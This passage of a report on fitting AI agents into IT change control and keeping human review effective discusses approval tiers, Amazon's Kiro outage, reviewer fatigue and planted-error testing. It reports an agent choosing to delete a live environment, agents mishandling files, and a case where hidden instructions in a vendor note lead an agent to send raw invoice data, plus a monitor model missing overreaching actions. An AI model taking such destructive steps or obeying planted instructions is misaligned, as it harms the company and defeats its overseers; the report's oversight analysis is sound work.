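| A person approves deletions after a dry run | Prevents it if the approver notices that the storage is live | Minutes or hours per deletion |
| Deletion takes effect after 48 hours | Makes it reversible, perhaps after a short outage | Almost none, but the storage stays occupied for two days |
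| Recent backup, stored separately | Doesn't prevent it, but shortens the disruption | None for the agent; staff time for practice restores |
| Rate limit | None, because one command was enough | Slows down bulk work |
| Stop button | None, because nobody can react within nine seconds | None |

Three of the four checks that could have prevented the deletion slow work very little. The fourth, approval, is the slowest, but the delay is acceptable if the company requires approval only for deleting live storage. If PocketOS deletes live storage twice a year and each approval takes ten minutes, the delay totals 20 minutes a year.

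Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs. This has caused some confusion, but being able to recover a database is worth it. In August 2026 a customer, meirelon, reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions weren't working. The volumes still appeared in the list, so meirelon kept trying to delete them. An agent could easily make the same mistake, so the system should label such volumes "scheduled for deletion".

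PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent, but only Railway could add the delay. Companies that let agents use a supplier's service depend on the supplier's safeguards, and those that protect users of its website may not apply to commands sent by programs. Before connecting an agent, an engineer should create a test database, delete it the same way the agent would, and try to recover it.

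## Fitting agents into IT change control

Permissions determine what an agent can do to a live system. Companies usually decide whether and when it should make a particular change through IT change control, the procedure for assessing, authorising, scheduling and recording changes. IT departments wrote these procedures for human engineers and scripts, and some of them don't suit agents.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

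ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, distinguishes three types of change.

| Type | Example | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Restart a reporting server by a fixed procedure | Somebody authorises the procedure once, and staff then use it without asking |
| Normal | Add a firewall rule | Somebody assesses and authorises each change before it happens |
| Emergency | Block an address that is attacking the website | A manager on call decides quickly, and staff complete the record afterwards |

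Many companies send their riskier normal changes to a change advisory board, a group from technical and business teams that often meets weekly. Its members can spot clashes that an engineer wouldn't know about, such as a firewall change planned for the night of the payroll run. But if the board meets on Thursdays, a repair that an agent works out on Friday must wait six days.

Most companies also require someone other than the author to approve a change. A colleague may notice a mistake the author missed, and a dishonest engineer would need an accomplice.

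Some of the risk tiers described earlier match these types well. Restarting one team's reporting server, a medium-tier action, resembles a standard change, and adding a firewall rule, a high-tier action, is a normal change. The low tier matches less well because IT departments usually treat a password reset as a service request rather than a change. Change control would probably not have helped with the Clorox calls, so a company can't rely on it to govern a service-desk agent.

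### Why agents don't quite fit the standard change

A company can authorise a standard change in advance because its steps are fixed. For the reporting server, the steps might be to stop accepting new reports, let the running ones finish, restart the server and check that it responds. An agent told to get the server working might find that the disk is full and delete some old files first. That could be a good repair, but nobody authorised the deletion, and the agent could delete records the company needs, such as last year's accounts.

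Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, trace the problem to the difference between automation and agents. Engineers can work out in advance what a conventional program will do, so approving the program amounts to approving its behaviour. An agent responds to inputs that no test covered, and its behaviour also depends on its memory and on other agents. Limiting an agent to a short list of commands doesn't help much, because even ten commands can form 111,110 different sequences of up to five, with repeats allowed, which is too many to review.

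The safest solution is to authorise a script and let the agent decide only when to run it. If the script restarts a server, the agent could still run it while the month-end accounts are being prepared, so the authorisation should specify which servers it covers and at what hours. It should also limit how often the script runs, because the agent could restart a server 40 times a night when whoever authorised the script probably expected two restarts a month.

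A company could instead approve a set of limits and let the agent choose the steps. The agent might be allowed to do anything to one server as long as it deletes nothing, finishes within ten minutes and leaves the server responding. It could then fix the full disk by adding space. But this relies on the company having thought of every limit that matters, and an agent could switch off the server's security software without breaking any of these three. This approach therefore suits test systems better than live ones. On a live system, the agent should submit anything outside the script as a normal change.

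Approving the agent itself, as a board would approve a new program, doesn't solve the problem either. Telukunta and colleagues object that this doesn't show whether the board can keep up with the variety of things the agent does. They propose giving each agent an error budget, an amount of failure the company agrees to tolerate over a period. Engineers already use these budgets for outages, and a team that uses up its budget typically stops releasing new features until the service is stable. An agent that used up its budget of wrong decisions would lose some autonomy. This is a sensible way to suspend a standard change, but it only works if somebody notices the wrong decisions.

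### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a spending tracker for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, went down for 13 hours. Engineers had allowed Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon makes and sells, to make some changes. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and software on which an application runs.

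The newspaper first reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

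Amazon published a rebuttal blaming the interruption on "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not on AI. It said the event affected a single service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. (The region was one of two in mainland China.) Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless a user configures it otherwise. Amazon's post calls the interruption "brief" but doesn't mention the 13 hours or the deletion.

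The Financial Times reported a second outage, involving another of Amazon's AI tools, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later said the outage had happened elsewhere in the company, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. Excessive permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. A script with the same permissions would have deleted it only if somebody had written that step into the script, and an engineer would have had to decide to delete it. Amazon told the newspaper that AI's involvement was a "coincidence", which is hard to accept if Kiro chose to delete the environment.

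Amazon is more convincing when it blames access controls. It can't guarantee that an agent will never choose a bad step, but it can require a second person to agree before anyone deletes a live environment. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Peer review can catch human mistakes as well as an agent's, so Amazon had reason to introduce it whichever was to blame, though The Decoder finds the change hard to reconcile with the claim of user error.

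Amazon's statements don't establish whether Kiro asked for approval before it deleted the environment. "User error" is a fair description if Kiro asked and the engineer agreed, but if the engineer had turned off the requests, Kiro made the decision. An anonymous senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention". Amazon has a commercial reason to play down the agent's part, because it sells Kiro and had set a goal of 80% weekly use among its staff, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

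### The disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, leaving customers unable to check out or see prices. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon attributed the failure to a faulty software deployment.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the shopping site's infrastructure, then asked staff to attend a meeting about recent outages. The Financial Times saw the briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper reported that Treadwell also wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior colleague's approval for any change made with AI.

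Amazon denied most of this in a second post, which Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates to 11 March. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

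The Financial Times and Amazon could both be right about the rule. The newspaper wrote that junior engineers "require" a senior's approval, which could describe an existing practice, while Amazon denies introducing a new one. It is also possible that Treadwell proposed the rule and Amazon dropped it. The role of AI is just as unclear. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, notes that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and that somebody had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Whoever removed it may have been correcting a mistake or avoiding embarrassment.

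There is better evidence for a different measure. Treadwell wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of its retail operation. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report, describes this as a temporary policy within a 90-day "reset", covering about 335 systems that can directly affect customers.

Slowing down changes to important systems makes more sense than singling out changes made with AI. A company knows which of its systems take customers' orders, but it often has to rely on engineers to say when they used AI. It is also unclear whether a rule for AI-assisted changes would have applied in the outage involving the wiki, since the engineer may have typed every command himself.

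### Who made the change and who answers for it

For approval purposes, a company should treat an agent as an extension of the engineer who gave it the job. If the agent counted as a separate author, that engineer could approve its work and appear to satisfy the two-person rule, even though only one person had looked at the change. An engineer who had named the wrong server when describing the problem to the agent would probably approve a change to that server.

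A company should count the agent and the person who instructed it as joint authors of a change, and have somebody else approve it. If an alert rather than a person started the agent, the team that runs the agent should count as the author. The approver has to come from outside that team, and the owner of the affected system is the natural choice. Separate approval uses up some of the time the agent saves, so it should apply only to changes that need prior approval anyway.

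A second agent can also check the change, but it shouldn't count as the second person. Telukunta and colleagues warn that agents which seem independent may fail in the same way if they share an underlying model.

Nobody can discipline an agent or make it pay damages, so people have to answer for what it does. No one person controls everything that can go wrong, so the company should divide responsibility before an incident.

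| Question after an incident | Who answers |
|---|---|
| Why could the agent use this procedure without asking? | The person who authorised the standard change |
| Why did this normal change go ahead? | The person who approved it |
| Why did the agent work on this problem? | The engineer who instructed it, or the team that connected it to the alert |
| Why was the agent able to do so much damage? | The people who set its permissions |

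The last row matters because the engineer who ran the agent is the easiest person to blame. Amazon blamed "user error", but someone else may have given the engineer the excessive permissions. In its March post about the outage involving the wiki, the company accepted that "our systems allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact".

### What the change record should contain

OpenText argues that an agent's changes should go through the same recorded process as a person's. This is sound advice, because an engineer investigating an outage needs one list of everything that changed beforehand. An agent's entry needs all the usual details, such as the exact change, the approver, the time and the result. It should also include:

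- the person who instructed the agent, or the alert that started it
- the versions of the model, its instructions and its tools
- the documents it relied on, and when somebody last updated them
- the type of change, and which standard procedure it followed, if any
- the method for reversing the change, and whether anyone has tested it

If the record had included the documents' dates, an approver might have noticed that the advice behind Amazon's March incident came from an old wiki page. Investigators could also have searched for other changes based on the same page.

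Every change record, including those for changes made by people, should note whether AI wrote or proposed any part of the change. Amazon said after the December outage that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is reassuring only if the company can tell which changes involved AI and compare their failure rate with that of other changes.

### Whether an agent may declare an emergency

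An emergency change gets a faster decision and fewer checks. If an agent can declare an emergency, it can reduce its own oversight, and an attacker can try to trigger this by writing "urgent" in a ticket. The agent should be able to request an emergency change, but the engineer on call should declare the emergency.

This causes delay when it does the most harm. The company can avoid much of it by preparing a few standard changes for outages, such as taking a faulty server out of service or restoring the previous version of a program. The agent could make these changes without asking when independent monitoring shows that, say, more than 5% of requests have failed for three minutes. The agent can't alter the measurement that triggers the change, and somebody has already assessed the steps.

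In a 2026 report by the vendor PagerDuty, 44% of organisations surveyed required human involvement when AI repaired problems that directly affect customers, according to Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute, dar poate crea probleme*. The figure doesn't show what the others allow, and some may not let AI make such repairs at all.

Somebody should review every emergency change within a day or so and keep a count of them. If a team's agent needs an emergency change every week, either the system is in a poor state or the team is labelling changes as emergencies to avoid the board.

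### Evidence on approval and stability

The best-known research on approving changes comes from Google Cloud's DevOps Research and Assessment programme (DORA, not to be confused with the EU's banking regulation). In its 2019 report, teams that needed formal approval from outside the team, such as from a change advisory board or a senior manager, performed worse at delivering software. The researchers found no evidence that these teams' changes failed less often. The report covered changes made by people, before companies had AI agents of this kind.

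This was a survey, so it can't prove that boards cause poor performance. Companies with fragile systems may be both slow and more inclined to set up boards. But boards could plausibly hurt performance, because teams facing slow approval may save up their work and release it in large batches that are harder to check. The finding is a reason to prefer a reviewer who knows the system over a distant committee. It doesn't show that agents' changes need no approval, since nobody in the study was approving an agent's work.

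For *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals between 13 June and 21 July 2025. Its researchers measured each person's AI adoption by how much they relied on AI, trusted its output and turned to it when they had a problem. They then compared people with similar traits, workplaces and processes but different levels of adoption.

In 2025, people who had adopted AI more reported higher throughput, meaning that changes reached live systems faster or more often. They also reported more instability, which DORA measures by how many releases need immediate repair and how many are unplanned releases made because of an incident. In 2024, every 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% increase in instability and a 1.5% fall in throughput. Greater AI adoption was therefore associated with more instability in both years,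 but its association with throughput reversed. DORA reported the 2025 estimates in different units, so it is hard to tell whether the instability had grown or shrunk.

Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised to see speed improve first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. His explanation may be right, but it doesn't guarantee that stability will improve later.

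The survey is limited as evidence about agents. It relies on self-reports, and DORA describes the results as comparisons, not proven effects. Respondents mostly used AI through chat and text prediction, so a person usually stood between the AI and the live system. However, 90% of respondents used AI, so a rule that seniors must approve every AI-assisted change would cover nearly every change.

Data from build and test runs also suggest that faster coding strains the later stages. CircleCI, which sells software that builds and tests code, analysed 28 million runs for its 2026 report. According to Thoughtworks' summary, only 70.8% of runs succeeded on the main branch, the shared copy of the code from which teams usually release. That was the lowest rate in five years, and recovering from a failure took 72 minutes on average. These failures were in builds and tests, not outages, and some will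 have stopped faults from reaching customers.

DORA's June 2026 report on the return from AI investment identifies testing and change approval as bottlenecks when developers produce code much faster, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026). A company can respond by hiring more approvers, or by finding changes it can release safely without a person approving each one.

### Gradual release and automatic rollback

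In a gradual release, a change first reaches a small part of the system, perhaps 1% of a website's visitors. Software compares the errors and delays these visitors encounter with everyone else's. If the results are good, the change goes to 10% and then to everyone. If they are bad, the software restores the old version (a rollback).

Suppose a website takes 1,000 orders a minute, and an agent's change stops customers from paying. (All numbers in this example and the next are illustrative.) If monitoring takes five minutes to detect the fault, the business loses 5,000 orders if the change went to everyone, but only 50 if it went to 1% of visitors. A human approver might have prevented the loss altogether, but might also have missed the fault, and finding an approver would have taken longer than five minutes.

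Small faults are harder to detect. Suppose the 1% of visitors make 1,000 requests an hour, of which five normally fail, and a bad change doubles that to ten. If the software rolls back whenever ten or more requests fail in the first hour, it will catch this change only about 54% of the time and will also undo about 3% of harmless changes. Waiting ten hours and rolling back at 75 failures would reduce both error rates to less than 1%. A careful gradual release can therefore take as long as an approval, though it uses much less staff time.

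Rollback also fails for some kinds of change. Playtech gives the example of an application that crashes after an update that also altered its database. An agent responds by restoring the application's previous version. The old version may not be able to read the new data, and restoring the old database would lose any orders customers placed since the update.

| Change by an agent | Can gradual release replace prior approval? | Reason |
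|---|---|---|
| New version of a website's search page | Usually | Faults show up quickly, and the old version still works |
| Security update for 5,000 laptops | Often, if the first batch is small | Somebody may have to repair the first laptops by hand |
| New layout for the orders database | No | Going back could lose orders |
| Firewall rule that exposes the payroll server | No | Everything appears to work, so no measurement gets worse |
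| Deleting and recreating a live environment | No | The deletion affects everything at once |

The release software has to be outside the agent's control; otherwise the agent could skip the 1% stage or change the rollback threshold. Someone also has to approve the stages and thresholds, much as they would approve a standard change. EU banks still have to show that they assessed and approved their changes, so a bank should check with its supervisor before it counts this arrangement as approval.

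DORA's survey found that instability was associated with worse products and more burnout, with no sign that it did less harm among people who used AI more. DORA made this comparison to test a version of the claim that instability matters less when teams can repair faults quickly. It didn't examine automatic rollback separately, but its findings are a reason to count rollbacks as failures even when few customers notice them.

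A company that lets agents make more changes also needs the capacity to roll more of them back. Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development, and the company responded by reviewing its quality controls and changing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity (InfoQ, *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development*, 2026). If an agent doubles the number of changes and the same share fail, the number of rollbacks also doubles, and two rollbacks are more likely to affect the same system at once. A company should test how many rollbacks it can carry out in an hour before it lets an agent release more changes.

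## Keeping human review effective

Prior approval helps only if the reviewer catches errors. Her chance of catching one is the d in the cost rule used earlier, and it can fall without anyone noticing. An engineer who studies every request in her first week may approve them at a glance six months later, and the change records will look the same.

### How an approval step decays

Most requests deserve approval. If an agent got 2% of its firewall changes wrong, for example, a reviewer would see 49 good requests for every bad one. Approving is nearly always right, so it becomes a habit, and the reviewer pays less attention. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue, and it gets worse as requests pile up.

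Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough, can affect even a well-rested reviewer if the agent's diagnosis sounds expert. Sending reviewers fewer requests reduces fatigue but may not make them more sceptical. A company can distinguish fatigue from automation bias by looking at when reviewers miss errors. If they miss more as the shift goes on, they are probably tired. If they miss as many early in the shift as late in it, they may trust the agent too much, or they may lack the knowledge or information to judge its proposals.

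Reviewers often see much less than the agent does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only that request has no reason to refuse it.

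Skill also fades without practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this "irony of automation" to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of work. It cites a multicentre observational study that found a risk of deskilling in colonoscopy among doctors who had used AI, and brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither study involved anyone supervising an agent, and the colonoscopy study can't rule out other causes because it was observational. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, Mitchell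 and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The argument is plausible for IT work, but the evidence doesn't establish the size of the effect.

When a reviewer approves a bad change, the record shows who approved it, but usually not how many other requests she had that day or what the screen left out. Managers can then blame her for a failure that their own staffing made likely. Whoever sets the reviewers' workload should also be held accountable for the failure.

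### What users of coding agents do

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic says users stop paying close attention over time, although the acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since careful users would also accept 93% of requests if that many were sensible.

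Many users give up approving individual actions altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work.)

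Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be right, but many interruptions are unrelated to catching dangerous actions. In about 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

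Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions that agents took through its public service for developers. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, without data on any checks that customers carried out elsewhere. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

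People who review an agent's code carefully can still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did so more often than others. Awareness alone therefore seems a poor remedy, although heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The sample was not representative, and the 61% includes developers who often skipped close review for only one type of action.

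*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

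These bad habits probably carry over to IT operations, because an IT agent's requests look much the same and often involve the same commands. The gap that Wu and colleagues found may matter even more there, since the work consists largely of actions and often produces no code to review.

The reassuring findings apply less well to IT operations. A developer normally gave the agent its task, can watch it work and can undo a bad edit through version control. Someone approving tickets for employees she has never met has none of these advantages, and she can't interrupt an agent she isn't watching. The 0.8% figure may also be too low for this setting, because nearly half the actions in the sample came from software engineering.

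### How many reviewers a company needs

Suppose an agent handles 2,000 tickets a day and 30% of them need approval (all numbers in this example are illustrative). At three minutes each, those 600 reviews take 30 hours, which is more than four reviewers can do in seven hours each. A single reviewer would have 42 seconds for each request, with no time to ask anybody a question.

Even five reviewers may not be enough, because one ticket can need several approvals. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a prototype whose runs needed between 1.3 and 9.3 approvals on average, depending on the task. A script granted them all, so the prototype doesn't show how long people would take. With two approvals per ticket, the company would need nine reviewers. Requests also arrive unevenly. If 150 arrive between nine and ten on a Monday morning, reviewers receive seven and a half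 hours of work in one hour.

The cheapest remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. Cutting the share of tickets that need approval from 30% to 10% leaves the company with 200 reviews, which take ten hours and need two reviewers. The company should use the cost rule to decide which approvals to drop. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same case by comparing a safeguard that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500, where a malicious request near the end is likely to be approved unread. Its results come from modelling, though, not from observing people.

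Another option is to let software decide some requests. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model checks each potentially risky action against what the user asked for. It isn't given the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the second model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

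In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review on "high-stakes infrastructure". An IT department could use such a model to screen medium-tier actions and send the doubtful ones to a person. People would still approve every high-tier action.

### What the reviewer needs to see

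Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen and made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
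| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary did 7.9 percentage points better than the log after statistical adjustment, but the difference could be chance, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The summary did no better than the log when a violation depended on several steps, and people approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen.

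Participants also rated both of the fuller screens as much more demanding than the short description, and they refused more of the safe requests when using them. If 12 of the 600 daily requests in the earlier example were wrong and the study's rates applied, reviewers with the summary would catch about nine of the 12, compared with about five for reviewers with the short description. But they would also refuse about 83 good requests a day instead of 49.

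The study's rates are unlikely to hold in a real queue. The volunteers were unpaid, were recruited through social media and spent about 20 minutes on the task. Half the requests they saw were unsafe, which would help keep them alert. The 42 seconds per decision in the capacity example is slightly longer than the median decision time with the log, but no volunteer had to make 600 decisions in a day. The experiment therefore provides considerable evidence about the effects of missing information but very little about fatigue.

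### How Tencent designed approvals for CodeBuddy

CodeBuddy, the Tencent coding agent described earlier, limits requests by letting some approvals last for a session or project. According to IMDA's case study, each user or organisation can also choose stricter or looser defaults for a project. Routine edits to a documentation site with no live passwords might need no approval, while a project with access to live systems would require more approvals. In IT operations, the system's owner should choose the defaults, because a tired reviewer has a reason to loosen them.

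For complicated commands, CodeBuddy adds an explanation in plain language. IMDA's example is a command that copies a database, compresses the copy and saves it in a backup folder. The explanation describes these steps and states that the user will have to enter the database password and that the original database will not change.

The explanation is far easier to read than the command, and an engineer can see at once that nothing will be deleted. But it leaves out that the file will be a complete, unencrypted copy of the database, which anyone with access to the folder could read. A reviewer who worries only about losing data would approve the command. For a database of customer records, the explanation should state who will be able to open the copy.

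The explanation is also written in the first person ("I'm going to create a full backup"), which suggests that the agent writes it. If so, an agent that has misunderstood the task will state its mistaken understanding clearly and confidently. An attacker who has misled the agent may control the explanation too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks that exploit automation bias with harmless-looking summaries or deliberately wear reviewers out. Hossain and colleagues avoid relying on the agent by building their summary from a separate record of what it did. A company should do the same for its high tier and show the exact command beside the summary.

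IMDA does not report how many bad commands CodeBuddy's users catch or whether the explanations help. The design is sensible, but it has not been publicly tested.

Adding steps to a review can help with the few requests that matter most, though nobody could follow them 140 times a day. IMDA suggests that reviewers give a written justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. For a firewall change, the network manager might read the ticket and note which devices need access before she opens the agent's proposal. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which measures like these reduced people's overreliance on AI, although users tended to like them less.

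### Limits, grouped requests and rotation

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends limiting the number of reviews per person, risk tier and period. At three minutes per review, a person could complete at most 140 in a seven-hour day, but their attention may give out well before that. A company could start with a limit of 80 and see whether reviewers catch more errors at 60 or as many at 100. With a limit of 80, the 600 daily requests would need eight reviewers.

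The company also has to decide what happens when every reviewer has reached the limit. Requests should wait or go to a manager. If the system approves them automatically, an attacker can flood the queue with harmless requests and then send a harmful one.

Grouping similar requests reduces the number of decisions without removing the review. For example, fifty identical laptop updates can go to the reviewer as one request. She may check the first three and approve the rest, so software should confirm that the items are identical and pull out any that differ. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together. This suits a test environment, but on a live system any harmful change would already have taken effect by the time the reviewer saw it.

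Breaks and rotation address fatigue more directly. Mitchell and colleagues support them with research on how rest affects vigilance and on boredom among people who supervise several unmanned vehicles. Reviewing IT requests is similar because reviewers also wait a long time for something to go wrong, but none of this research establishes how long their shifts should be.

Rotation can also help reviewers keep their skills if they spend part of their time resolving tickets without the agent. If each does this one day a week, the company in the example needs six reviewers instead of five. The tickets they close on those days offset some of the extra staffing cost.

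### Planted errors and the override rate

The override rate is the share of requests that reviewers reject or change. IMDA warns that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. A low rate may also mean that the agent is good, since a company that switched to a better agent would expect the rate to fall.

The rate alone can't settle this. If reviewers seldom reject good requests, then

override rate ≈ p × d

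where p is the chance that a request is wrong and d is the chance that the reviewer catches it. An override rate of 1% could mean that the agent is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches everything. It could equally mean that the agent is wrong 5% of the time and she catches a fifth of its errors.

A company can measure d separately by planting requests it knows to be wrong in the queue and counting how many the reviewer refuses. If she catches 19 out of 20, an override rate of 1% suggests that the agent is wrong only about 1% of the time. If she catches four, the agent's true error rate is probably nearer 5%, and most of its mistakes are getting through. The company can also use d to correct the record of clean runs that it relies on to justify relaxing oversight.

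Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches four of the 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 42%. Measuring the whole team is quicker. If five reviewers each get two planted errors a day, the company has 100 results after two working weeks, and the planted errors make up less than 2% of their reviews.

Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among agents' approval requests to see whether reviewers notice them. Airport security already does something similar. Software inserts pictures of weapons and other threats into X-ray images of luggage, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research on how well this measures a screener's performance. The airport research supports the method in general, but it is harder to create a convincing fake of a wrong firewall rule than of a gun in a suitcase.

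The planted errors should copy mistakes that agents have really made, such as a rule that covers too many addresses. If the planted errors are absurd, reviewers will catch them all and d will look too high. They should appear at different times of day, so that the company can tell fatigue from bias. The software that carries out changes must refuse a planted request even after someone approves it. Reviewers should know that the company plants errors but not which requests contain them, and the company should tell them soon afterwards what they missed.

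Other measures cost less because the approval system already records them, but every one of them can have an innocent explanation.

| What the record shows | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reject very few requests | They approve everything | The agent is rarely wrong |
| Reviews get faster while approvals stay the same | Reviewers have stopped reading | They have learned the work, or the screen has improved |
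| Complex changes take no longer to review than simple ones | Reviewers skim both | Complex changes come with better summaries |
| One person rejects far fewer requests than the others | That person isn't checking | That person gets easier tickets |

These figures help the company decide where to look. If reviews get faster but reviewers still catch the planted errors, the company doesn't need to step in. If the catch rate also falls, Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving the reviewers a break, other work or retraining.

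Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that a company could reuse the data to appraise staff. Appraising staff this way would also distort the measures. A reviewer who knows that her manager wants at least a minute per request can open one, wait 61 seconds and approve it without reading it. She might also reject a few good requests each week so that her override rate doesn't look too low. In the EU, an AI system that scored reviewers for their managers could count as high-risk under the AI Act, for the same reason as the ticket router that ranks technicians. Reporting results for the whole team avoids much of this and is usually enough to show whether the workload is too high.

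## Preparing staff to use and supervise agents

A company can set sensible limits for an agent and still get poor results, because its staff decide how to treat the agent. Employees may phone a technician they know instead of using it, and technicians may accept its diagnoses without checking them. Preventing this is part of organisational change management, the work of preparing staff for a new way of working. (Despite the similar name, it is a different thing from IT change control.)

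The employees who file requests, the IT specialists who work alongside the agent and the managers who sponsor it need different preparation because they have different reasons for using or avoiding it.

### What the October 2026 survey found

Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring networks, applications and employees' devices, published a survey on autonomous IT operations in October 2026. It covered 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight*). In the survey, 90% of companies wanted to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77% hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* adds that 41% considered their IT environment prepared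 and 51% lacked enough oversight of their agents' performance and reliability.

Some reports of these results are less precise than the originals. In the headline of The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026), the 77% who hesitate become 77% who "require" human approval, a stronger claim. Lagonsin writes that companies have automated 19% of their IT operations on average, but Kobie (2026), in *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*, writes that one in five organisations runs automated IT operations, which is a different statistic.

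Riverbed's survey found demand for AI that takes authorised actions and a shortage of tools that monitor how agents behave. The company also has a commercial interest in both findings, since it announced a product of each kind in May 2026 (Help Net Security, *Riverbed introduces new Aternity tools for autonomous IT operations*, 2026). The answers may still be accurate, but another vendor's survey gives a different impression. Cisco (2026), which sells network equipment, reports that 80% of network operators now accept high or full AI autonomy on live networks. Its respondents also wanted approval gates and a way to override the AI, so "high autonomy" may include human approval of important actions, and much of the apparent disagreement between the surveys could come from their wording.

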